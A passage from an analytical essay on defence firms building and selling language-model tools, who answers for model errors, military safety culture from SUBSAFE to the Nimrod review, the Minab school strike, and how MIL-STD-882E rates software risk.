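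In December 2024, OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership meant to add language models to these systems, starting with defence against drones. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). Quartz reported that the models under consideration included GPT-4o and o1, and that they were intended to combine urgent data quickly and reduce the burden on operators. An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One (2024) that the tools would help operators assess threats faster and make better decisions.

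The announcement, published by ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), promised a better ability to "detect, assess and respond" to aerial threats in real time. Language models are not equally suited to these three tasks. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers more than 400 metres in ten seconds. A model like o1, which works through a problem before answering, could easily take that long, so it would be a poor choice for detecting the drone or aiming at it. It might do well at assessment, such as by combining a radar track, a sentry's radio message and last week's reports into two sentences for a tired operator.

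Little is public about what the partnership produced. Anduril has done well in the same field, and in October 2025 the US Army chose its system for counter-drone fire control after a competition that Ames describes in *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (2025). Fire control, which means working out where a target will be and when to shoot, is a narrow control task. The award is therefore almost no evidence about Anduril's use of OpenAI's models, though it is good evidence of the company's skill with fire-control systems.

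Even in narrow systems, one company doesn't always supply both the machine and the software that directs it. Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, reports that six other companies will compete to write the autonomy software for these aircraft, which are to fly alongside piloted fighters. The Air Force is separating the airframe from the software that flies it, much as the Pentagon wants to separate Maven from any one language model. An autonomy supplier can at least design for a stated aircraft and mission, whereas OpenAI and Nvidia make their base models without knowing what aircraft, if any, an answer will affect.

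### Lockheed Martin sells its workshop

Lockheed Martin's AI Factory is a set of tools for building and running AI systems, including narrow models and language models. According to Aerospace America, it takes in raw data, helps staff label it, trains and tests models, and monitors them in use for drift. Drift is the gradual loss of accuracy that occurs when the world stops resembling the training data. For example, a model trained to read one air force's maintenance records will drift when the mechanics switch to a new form.

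Two of the tools directly involve language models. Navigator is a secure chat service, and Genesis lets employees build agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out steps with other software. Lockheed Martin's *Astris AI* (2025) reports 75,000 employees using Navigator and more than 16,000 agents built with Genesis between the start of 2025 and late October. At over 50 new agents a day, the company could not fully analyse the hazards of each one. Most would not need it, since an agent that tidies a sales report cannot hurt anyone. But the company needs a dependable way to identify the few agents that deal with something dangerous, and the published account does not explain how it does this.

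Lockheed Martin relies on open-weight models here. Its Skunk Works division used Meta's Llama in software work for the Joint Simulation Environment, a virtual battlefield where the US Navy and Air Force test fighter aircraft. The model helped engineers understand parts of the complicated simulation that they had little experience with. According to Aerospace America, operators can now also question a "knowledge agent" about the simulation and have it set up test scenarios. A mistake there wastes time at first, but it could do more harm later if a badly built scenario made a fighter look better than it was.

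In December 2024 Lockheed Martin formed a subsidiary, Astris AI, to sell these tools to outsiders. Its target markets include finance and healthcare as well as defence, energy and manufacturing. The marketing relies on the transfer claim. Adam Broecker, who chairs the subsidiary, calls the product a realisation of "what has already been proven", and Lockheed Martin describes it as "defense-grade". The early customers that the company and Aerospace America name are closer to Lockheed Martin's own industry. X-Bow makes solid rocket motors, and Albany Engineered Composites makes aircraft parts. A bank or hospital may have signed up without publicity, but the known sales so far are mostly to firms that resemble Lockheed Martin's suppliers.

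A hospital that bought the platform would get access controls made for classified work, which should protect patients' records well, and a routine for testing and monitoring models. But Lockheed Martin could not tell the hospital which wrong answers injure patients. The hospital would have to write tests for those errors itself or hire someone who knew medicine.

### Models made for defence

IBM's Defense Model is a more specialised product. IBM started from its Granite models and added information from Janes, which has long published reference works on military equipment. The model can run on air-gapped networks, and firms that build military systems such as Maven can connect it to them. According to Vincent's *A first look at IBM's new large language model* in DefenseScoop, Janes delivers new data separately through secure feeds, and the model searches that data when answering a question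 instead of relying only on what it learned in training. If a country buys a new missile, Janes can update a record without anyone having to retrain the model.

Ben Conklin of Janes went further and promised that the model would give "the right answer" where the internet would usually give a wrong one. Janes's method only partly supports that promise. It collects facts from manufacturers, air shows and government statements, so its analysts can trace a figure to its source, but manufacturers have an incentive to overstate how well their weapons perform. The model can also misread a correct record. Conklin and IBM's Vanessa Hunt contrasted the product with models trained on the internet from the outset, but that is hard to reconcile with IBM's own list of Granite's training text, which includes web pages. The useful difference is that IBM, unlike most suppliers, tells customers what went into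 the base model.

Some start-ups promise models more specialised for military work. Smack Technologies has raised $32 million and trains models on military intelligence and operators' experience. Its co-founder Andrew Markoff, a former Marine, argues that commercial models cannot plan a large raid, in which aircraft, sensors and weapons from many places must arrive in an exact order. "There is no training set for World War Three", he told Defense One, so experts have to supply the knowledge. If he is right, Smack also has no record of such a war to test its models against, which limits what it can prove. Its evaluators will have to rely on exercises, simulations and the judgement of the same kind of expert.

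Military experience does not remove the ordinary weaknesses of language models either. Pete Walker, a retired Navy commander at the defence firm IntelliGenesis, warns that large models tend to tell users what they want to hear. His company is working on a method to make a model challenge the assumption in a question. Such a model might point out to the logistics officer that she had assumed an aircraft without an open fault was ready to fly.

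British prime contractors are supporting a shared model. In June 2026 Cosine, a London AI company, launched a coalition to build Lumen Sovereign and train it on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer, according to Constantin's *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (2026). BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and Leonardo UK have signed memoranda of understanding to help design it, alongside banks and telephone companies. The coalition appeals to the contractors because the model would work on classified networks without foreign suppliers. Cosine's existing software is also good at old programming languages such as Ada and Fortran, which many weapons still depend on, according to Mena's *The UK Is Building Its Own AI* (2026).

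A memorandum of understanding records an intention and usually commits nobody to buy. The planned uses also span more than 30 kinds of work, from cybersecurity tests to clinical trials and legal review. Cosine aimed to have the model ready for use by the end of 2026. Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems* reports that Cosine will build, train and operate it entirely in the United Kingdom. As with the Turkish models, that leaves open where the starting weights will come from. If Cosine pre-trains Lumen from scratch, the British primes will have helped to design a base model, but Cosine will have made it.

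### Who answers for the aircraft that was not ready

The logistics officer's request shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. Suppose an agency has fine-tuned Nemotron, which runs within Palantir's software, and the model reports the aircraft marked "ground runs only" as ready. The crew discovers the mistake on the runway. The mistake has at least four possible explanations.

- The base model handles mechanics' shorthand badly. Nvidia made it and can improve the next release, but licences for open-weight models generally disclaim any warranty.
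- The agency fine-tuned the model on old records in which clerks had used the phrase loosely. The agency chose those records and owns the resulting weights, so the tuned model's behaviour is its responsibility, shared with Palantir if Palantir's engineers ran the training.
- The software cut the mechanic's note short before the model saw it. Whoever configured that step has to answer, and this will often be Palantir.
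- The commander let the flight schedule depend on the model's summary without a mechanic's signature. That was the customer's decision, and a better model would only have postponed the accident.

An investigator can use the log to separate some of these causes. If the model did not receive the full note, the software is at fault. If it did, the investigator can give the same input to the base model and the tuned model many times each, since answers vary from run to run. Frequent errors from both suggest that the weakness came from Nvidia, while errors from the tuned model alone suggest that it came from the agency's training. These checks require the exact input and both sets of weights, which a team that retrains every few days may not have kept.

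The same reasoning gives a rough division of responsibility for the other products, based on who can find and correct a fault. A contract may assign legal liability differently.

| Product | Base model | Tuned model | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir's offer with Nemotron | Nvidia | The agency, with Palantir where it helps | Palantir for the software, the agency for its use |
| Lattice with OpenAI's models, as planned | OpenAI | OpenAI and Anduril, which supplies the data | Anduril, and the force that sets the rules |
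| Astris AI's tools with Llama | Meta | Whoever runs the fine-tuning, usually the customer or Astris | The customer, with Astris for the platform |
| IBM Defense Model | IBM | IBM, with Janes for the facts | The firm that integrates it and the military user |
| Smack Technologies' models | Not established | Smack | Smack and the military user |
| Lumen Sovereign | Cosine, if it trains from scratch | Cosine | Each prime, bank or ministry that puts it to use |

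A model maker that keeps its weights private can do more to control how its model is used. OpenAI's contract for the Pentagon's classified networks limits it to serving its models from the cloud, and its national security lead, Katrina Mulligan, has said publicly that this prevents anyone from building them directly into weapons. Nvidia and Meta cannot restrict a model this way once a customer has downloaded it. But a maker that runs its own model may still know little about how it is used. According to Defense One, Emil Michael told reporters that Anthropic had to ask Palantir whether Anthropic's model had been used in the American raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

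Michael also holds that AI companies are responsible for safeguarding their models against exploitation, as Stassis reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). This is reasonable when the maker hosts the model, but with open weights, the customer's fine-tuning can weaken the maker's safeguards, sometimes by accident. The principle also concerns people who mean harm, and no one in the runway case meant to harm the crew.

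Prime defence contractors are normally responsible for their subcontractors' work, which is possible because they receive drawings, test records and a right to inspect the factory. A firm that downloads a base model gets the weights, some documentation and a licence. It can refuse to use the model, or add checks strong enough that a wrong answer does little damage, but it cannot return the model and ask the supplier to explain why it failed. When the customer replaces the model with a rival supplier's, as the Pentagon did with Maven, the firm must work out again which of its checks the new model needs.

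## What a military safety culture is and who carries it

The transfer claim depends on arms makers having a safety culture. The phrase came into use after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, when advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency put part of the blame on how people at the plant thought about danger. *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), by the British psychologist James Reason, gives one of the most influential accounts. Reason describes a safety culture as mainly an informed one, in which the people who run a system know what could make it fail. Staff report their own errors and near misses. Managers punish recklessness but not honest mistakes, because staff would otherwise stop reporting. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever knows most, whatever their rank, and afterwards the organisation changes its practices in response to what it has learned.

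Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts observed similar habits on American aircraft carriers in the 1980s. Young crews, many of whose members moved on every year, launched and landed jets in quick succession amid fuel and bombs. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority, and the duty, to stop flight operations if he saw a danger, without first asking a superior. Nobody punished a sailor for a false alarm. People who write about these ships often retell the story of a seaman on the USS Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and held a ceremony the next day to commend him.

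Safety culture is easily confused with other military virtues. Compliance means following the written rules, including rules that miss a danger. Discipline means carrying out orders promptly, whereas the sailor who stops a launch contradicts an officer. Secrecy limits who may learn of a fault, while Reason's reporting habit depends on telling people about it. Arms makers are usually strong in all three, so a visitor who saw the badges, checklists and locked doors could overrate their safety culture.

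### Can good habits prevent accidents?

La Porte and his colleagues believed that habits like these, along with training and spare capacity, let some organisations run dangerous technology far more reliably than anyone would expect. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that a system will sooner or later have a serious accident, however good its staff, if its parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee (interactive complexity) and each event triggers the next too fast for anyone to step in (tight coupling). Complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling calls for central control and drilled responses, and Perrow doubted that one organisation could provide both.

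Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two views on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a hard case for Perrow, since no American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, but he found many near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a sentry in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at several airfields. At one of them, Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida, because a test tape was simulating a launch from Cuba just as a real satellite came over the horizon.

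Sagan also found that backups could create danger. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could check whether the base still existed if contact with the radar was lost. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar station, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber together, as they expected to in a Soviet attack. Sagan thought the services learned less from such events than they could have, because officers played down embarrassing reports and blamed individuals.

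La Porte replied that he and his colleagues had only tried to explain unusually good performance and had never promised freedom from accidents. The evidence can support him too, since people caught both of the 1962 errors in time and the crash near Thule set off no nuclear explosion. But a clean record is not proof of safety, because the Air Force had one on the night an officer in a car had to stop its fighters.

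### Thresher and the submarine safety programme

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving test off Cape Cod, killing 112 officers and sailors and 17 civilians (Eccles, *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy*, 2013). The usual explanation, repeated by the military news service DVIDS, is that a salt-water pipe failed in the engine room, the flooding led to further malfunctions, and the submarine sank below the depth its hull could stand. Some later analysts think an electrical failure came first.

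During Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, workers had used ultrasound, then a new method, to test 145 of the boat's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand sea pressure. They found that 14 per cent were below standard, which suggested more than 400 bad joints in total. But the yard tested only as many as it could without delaying the ship, so Thresher went to sea with most of the joints untested by ultrasound.

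The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, two months after the sinking, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships. Eccles describes the programme's purpose as "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can recover if water gets in. It does not cover the reactor, the torpedoes or the success of the mission. This narrow scope keeps the list of critical parts short enough for people to check every one.

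*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) explained the programme to Congress in the year the space shuttle Columbia broke up. For each critical part, the yard must keep what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, which is a record of a measurement or test that somebody else can verify, not just a foreman's assurance that the weld is good.

The Navy also divides decision-making power, which Duryea calls "separation of powers" in *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*. A programme manager controls the money and the schedule. Engineers in a separate chain of command set the technical requirements, and the manager can choose only among options they accept. A third group audits the work. An uncertified submarine may not dive freely, so an engineer who withholds agreement can delay a boat worth billions. Duryea adds that everyone in the programme, from new workers to three-star admirals,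 must take annual training and pass an exam on it. Each April, people at the bases and shipyards read out the names of the dead. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, regards these memorials as part of the safety culture, according to WHRO (2023).

WHRO also reports that the Navy lost 16 submarines to accidents before Thresher and has lost one since, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which had not gone through SUBSAFE. The comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect, because the 16 losses go back to 1915 and include small, primitive boats. Still, six decades without losing a certified submarine is strong evidence that the programme achieves its limited aim.

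### Nimrod and the safety case that became paperwork

Britain had the right documents but still lost Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance plane, on 2 September 2006. The plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had met a hot pipe, as Haddon-Cave (2017) told an audience of nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the crew could not reach that part of the aircraft, which had no fire protection.

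Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official review. He published it in October 2009 with 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. BAE Systems had written the Nimrod's safety case with the ministry's project team, and QinetiQ, a defence research company, had acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. He called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

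BAE had left some 40 per cent of the hazards on its list "open" and did not tell the ministry how many. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* summarises Haddon-Cave's explanation for this carelessness. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form to fill in. This resembles the reasoning Sagan described. The ministry was also under orders to cut costs, and Haddon-Cave thought that its leaders had let business targets distract them from airworthiness.

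He added a questioning culture to Reason's habits, in which people ask "what if?" and "why?" instead of accepting the file. He also wanted shorter documents. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists his six principles, including that a safety case should be "home-grown". The ministry created a separate regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010.

Both programmes had rules, records and an outside reviewer. The Navy's reviewers could keep a submarine in harbour, and they reported through a different chain of command from the people responsible for the schedule. QinetiQ's independence was mostly nominal, and nobody used the power to ground the fleet until 14 people had died. The inquiries also led to lasting changes in who held authority, which a reprimand for BAE would not have achieved.

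### Contractor or customer?

In both cases the strongest safeguards belonged to the state. The Navy certifies the submarines, and the ministry appointed Haddon-Cave. This suggests an alternative to the transfer claim, in which the customer, the certifier and the investigator hold the safety culture and the contractor behaves safely because they force it to.

Bradken, an American foundry in Tacoma that cast steel for submarine hulls, provides good evidence for the rival view. Its laboratory director, Elaine Thomas, falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches and pleaded guilty in 2021. According to the Justice Department, she said she had changed some results because she thought it "stupid" of the Navy to require tests at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit. The foundry worked for one of the world's most admired safety programmes, and Thomas did not share the programme's beliefs.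 But a colleague in the laboratory noticed the fraud, which the Navy and its shipbuilders had missed for 30 years.

The law also gives contractors less reason to go beyond what the customer asks. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. The US Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This gives a firm a reason to report the dangers it knows about but little reason to look for others.

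Contractors still carry part of the safety culture. The Navy relies on shipyards to know how to make the welds it inspects, and a designer often sees a danger years before a certifier does. Customers also fail. The Navy built Thresher in its own shipyard, and the British Ministry of Defence accepted a safety case that its own staff should have rejected. It seems that contractors supply knowledge and trained people, who work safely when someone with power over the schedule keeps checking their work.

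This matters for language models because defence contractors supply so many of them to civilians. When Lockheed Martin's subsidiary sells its AI tools to a manufacturer, or Baykar's foundation offers a chatbot to the public, no Navy engineer can withhold a certificate. The firm keeps its employees' habits, but has to create the rest of the safety culture itself or find a civilian regulator that will.

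### The Army memo

Newer defence firms have had less time to acquire safety habits, and they advertise their speed. In July 2025 the US Army gave Anduril $100 million and 11 months to build a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* names Palantir and Microsoft among the partners. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reports that Anduril boasted of field-testing a prototype eight weeks after winning the contract.

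On 5 September the office of the Army's chief technology officer rated the prototype "very high risk". Stone, who saw the internal memo for Reuters, quotes its central complaint as "We cannot control who sees what". The Army also could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'* reports that any authorised user could reach all the data, the system kept no log of activity, and several applications from other suppliers had serious vulnerabilities. Palantir's own products are known for their permission controls and logs.

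Palantir replied that the Army had found no vulnerabilities in its platform, and Anduril called the findings out of date. The Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said that his staff and the companies had fixed most of the problems within days or weeks, though one application still needed work. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) quotes Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, as explaining that "we turned on all of the features that Lattice already had". Luckey accused whoever leaked the memo of bad faith.

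These replies are compatible with the memo. Even if each company made a sound component, the combined system could still let everyone read everything, which is the kind of interaction that worried Perrow. The missing controls may only have been switched off, which would have been easy to fix, but the developers had still put a network into a field exercise without them. An Army official objected in writing, and the faults were fixed. On this evidence, the Army supplied at least part of the safety culture. The memo concerned attackers more than accidents, so it provides little evidence of how either firm handles hazards to its own side.

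The Army later adopted the system widely. In June 2026, after trials with two divisions, it put Anduril in charge of the network's common data layer (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). The decision falls within a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion (DefenseScoop, 2026). In October, Anduril received a further award worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, starting with I Corps (Lawrence, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026). The initial commitment, for the base period, was $162.8 million (McMiler, *Anduril Lands Up to $1.8B Army NGC2 Fielding Contract*, 2026). Adoption shows that the Army was satisfied, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the risk has gone without a second assessment as frank as the first.

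### The case for speed, and Baykar's twenty tests a day

The developers planned to work on NGC2 for three weeks at a time, give the result to soldiers, and start on the next version while the comments came in. There is a serious safety argument for this. Users find faults that designers did not imagine, and a fault costs less to repair in a prototype than in a thousand vehicles. Slow programmes can preserve mistakes for decades, as the Nimrod programme did. In wartime, delay also harms soldiers who go without equipment that would have protected them. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* describes the need to act with "speed and acceptable risk", and the term "acceptable risk" could come from any system safety manual.

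Bayraktar makes the boldest claim for speed. According to Bulut Kartal (2026), in *Selçuk Bayraktar, Baykar'ın teknoloji geliştirme hızını anlattı*, he told an engineering conference in November 2026 that Baykar does as much innovation and testing in a day as all of Europe does in a year. He compared the company to a Formula 1 team and mentioned perhaps 20 tests a day with 20 different aircraft, on new munitions, electronic warfare systems or software. The claim cannot be literally true, because it would mean that Europe, which builds Airbus airliners and three kinds of fighter, runs only about 20 tests a year. Baykar may still deserve to boast about its pace, since its aircraft have no crew, so it can crash a prototype without endangering a pilot, and its customers send back experience from real wars.

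But a count of tests mostly measures how fast a firm learns whether things work. Finding rare failures takes many trials of one unchanged design. If a device passes *n* independent tests in a row, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A munition that passed all of one day's 20 tests could still fail one time in seven. Five thousand successes, a year's work at Baykar's pace, would bring the limit down to 0.06 per cent, but only if the design stayed the same throughout, and Bayraktar's point is that Baykar changes something every day.

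Fast iteration is safest where a failure is easy to see, does little damage and stays contained, as when a drone falls into an empty field. When a language model invents a plausible sentence, the failure may meet none of these conditions, because the user often has no way of noticing it.

### Fewer independent testers

Congress created the Pentagon's office for operational testing in 1983, largely because it did not trust the services to evaluate their own weapons. The office's director approves test plans for major programmes and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and stopped contractors from supporting it. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

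The services kept their own test agencies, so testing continued. But the office with the least stake in a favourable result shrank at the same time as suppliers began to deliver new software every few weeks. The smaller office can still write reports as blunt as the Army memo, though it will have time to write fewer of them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Early reports, such as The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), put it at 175 or more. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in those 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and command software. By July, Maven had supported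 almost all of some 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus.

Nobody has suggested that the missile malfunctioned. It seems to have hit the building its crew aimed at, so on the narrow reading of the Pentagon's safety standard, the strike was not a mishap. The error was in the information behind the strike, and processing information is also what a language model does.

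Within two weeks, military investigators reached a preliminary finding that American forces were responsible and that old data was to blame. Just Security describes an outdated target code from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that a common human error was the better explanation.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports how the school could have been hit by mistake. It stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that analysts had probably put on a target list long before the war. They either missed the new walls and separate entrance visible in satellite pictures or failed to record the school, which appeared even in business listings. Officers review targets again a day or two before a strike and can ask for a computer to compare old and new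 images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, think more AI might have saved the children.

CNN's sources blamed senior commanders. Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after 'bypassed warnings'* retells their account, in which the commanders ignored warnings about outdated targets out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. Bloomberg reported that the Maven software had recommended the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays that report alongside the view of David Petraeus, a retired general, that AI helped with the targeting but a person decided.

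All these accounts could be true at once. An analyst could have left an old record uncorrected, Maven ranked the site using that record, a commander dismissed a warning, and an officer with little time approved the strike. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Albergotti notes that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. That planning time also gave people a chance to notice mistakes. Losing it makes the process tightly coupled, in Perrow's sense, which would be concerning even if all of Maven's recommendations had faithfully reflected its data.

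Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He added that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent such harm and so do not get them, which again makes safety depend on what the customer requests. A sailor on a carrier deck can stop flights over a lost tool, but the commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus complains that no rule requires a pause or an independent audit after a strike like this one.

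The military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school in Iran had been hit, an official told the Associated Press (2026). Investigators reportedly submitted their report in April, according to Egypt Independent, and lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had not published it by 26 November.

A military can learn from a failure while keeping its findings secret. The Navy kept most records of the Thresher inquiry classified for more than half a century, but it changed its shipyards' rules within months. The Pentagon may also have corrected its target lists in secret. But the companies that connect language models to Maven, and the armies that buy similar systems, have no published findings to help them decide whether to change the data, the software or the time reviewers get.

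## How weapons software is shown to be safe

An inspector can test a submarine weld against a limit, but software has no similar property to measure. A program does not wear out, but it can run correctly for years and then fail when it receives a combination of inputs that nobody tried. Weapons engineers therefore decide in advance how much checking a program needs, based on the harm it could cause and on who could still intervene. For contractors to the American armed forces, the main rules are in MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's system safety standard.

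Change 1, issued in September 2023, is still the latest amendment, according to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety* (2023). Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that it was meant to bring civilian harm into the standard. A 2022 Pentagon plan had called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features that protect civilians, such as a way to abort a missile after launch. Change 1 defines civilian harm as deaths, injuries and damage that result from military operations, whether or not anything malfunctioned. But the changes Hales lists do not alter the definition of a mishap, so a strike on a wrongly chosen building is still hard to fit into the analysis.

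The Pentagon also considered replacing MIL-STD-882E with a non-government standard. A working group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation. It rejected that one partly because it had no mandatory table for ranking risks and did not require anyone to approve a risk before exposing people to it. By October 2024 the group had instead listed 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*). The Air Force was to draft a successor, 882F, if the Pentagon's standardisation council agreed to keep the standard.

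### From a list of hazards to a signature

Engineers start by listing hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a mishap. On a drone, a battery that can overheat is a hazard, a fire in the hangar is the mishap, and a faulty charger is one possible cause. Engineers look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the way people use them and the surroundings. They record each one in a tracking system that both the contractor and the government can read. Such a system would have made it hard for BAE to keep the number of open hazards on the Nimrod to itself.

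For each hazard, engineers rate how bad the mishap could be. Any one result in a category's row is enough to put a mishap in that category. Engineers also use a scale for environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
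| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

The scale gives its highest rating to any accident that could cause at least one death, so an accident that could kill a mechanic gets the same rating as one that could kill a hundred passengers. A manager cannot use the ratings alone to decide which to fix first.

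Engineers then estimate how often the mishap would happen during the life of one item and look up the risk.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur at some time | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
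| Remote: unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: so unlikely that one can assume it will not occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated: cannot occur | None | None | None | None |

"Improbable" generally means less than one in a million. According to conference slides published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, the figure came from the munitions world, where it seemed "unapproachable", and a committee jumped to it from one in a thousand because it had too few levels to go down tenfold at a time. Testing alone can rarely confirm such a low rate, because that would take about three million flawless trials of an unchanged design. Engineers usually have to combine tests with data on components and analysis of how those components could fail together.

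The next task is to reduce the risk, and the standard ranks the remedies by effectiveness. The best is a design without the hazard, such as a battery that cannot burn. Design changes that make the mishap rarer or milder come second, followed by devices that interrupt it, such as an automatic cut-off, and then alarms. Warning signs, written procedures and training come last. Training cannot move a hazard into the "eliminated" row, and engineers should avoid relying on these last measures alone where someone could die or be seriously injured.

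Engineers verify that the remedies work, and a named official then accepts the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. Pentagon acquisition rules require more senior officials to accept higher risks. For a serious or high risk, a representative of the users must also formally agree. If the risk later proves greater than expected, an official must accept it again.

### Rating software by what it controls

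This procedure works poorly for software because engineers can't estimate a program's failure rate from the history of similar parts. The Department of Defense says the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine. In a conference briefing, Smith describes a cautious workaround for fault trees, which are diagrams that start from an accident and trace back through the failures that could cause it. Unless analysis supports a lower figure, engineers give the software error a probability of one, which means they assume the program will fail and check whether the rest of the system can handle the failure.

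MIL-STD-882E assesses software by its degree of control instead of its probability of failure. Engineers assign the software to one of five control categories and combine that category with the severity of the possible mishap to get a software criticality index from 1 to 5. Software with an index of 1 needs the most work.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
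|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no planned chance for anyone or anything else to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
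| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies information that matters to safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Software with index 5 needs no safety work once engineers have confirmed the rating. At index 4, the developers must run tests aimed specifically at safety. At index 3, they must run those tests in depth and also analyse the requirements and the architecture (the main parts and their connections). Index 2 adds analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. The index measures how much checking the software needs, so a program with index 1 may be safe after the checks.

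A programme can leave the work incomplete, but it must document the resulting risk. If the work for index 1 is incomplete, the software's contribution counts as a high risk, and the programme manager must either pay for the analysis or prepare a case for someone to accept that risk. For index 2, it counts as a serious risk. The rules also cover commercial software, so a contractor can't leave a model out of the analysis just because it came from Nvidia or OpenAI.

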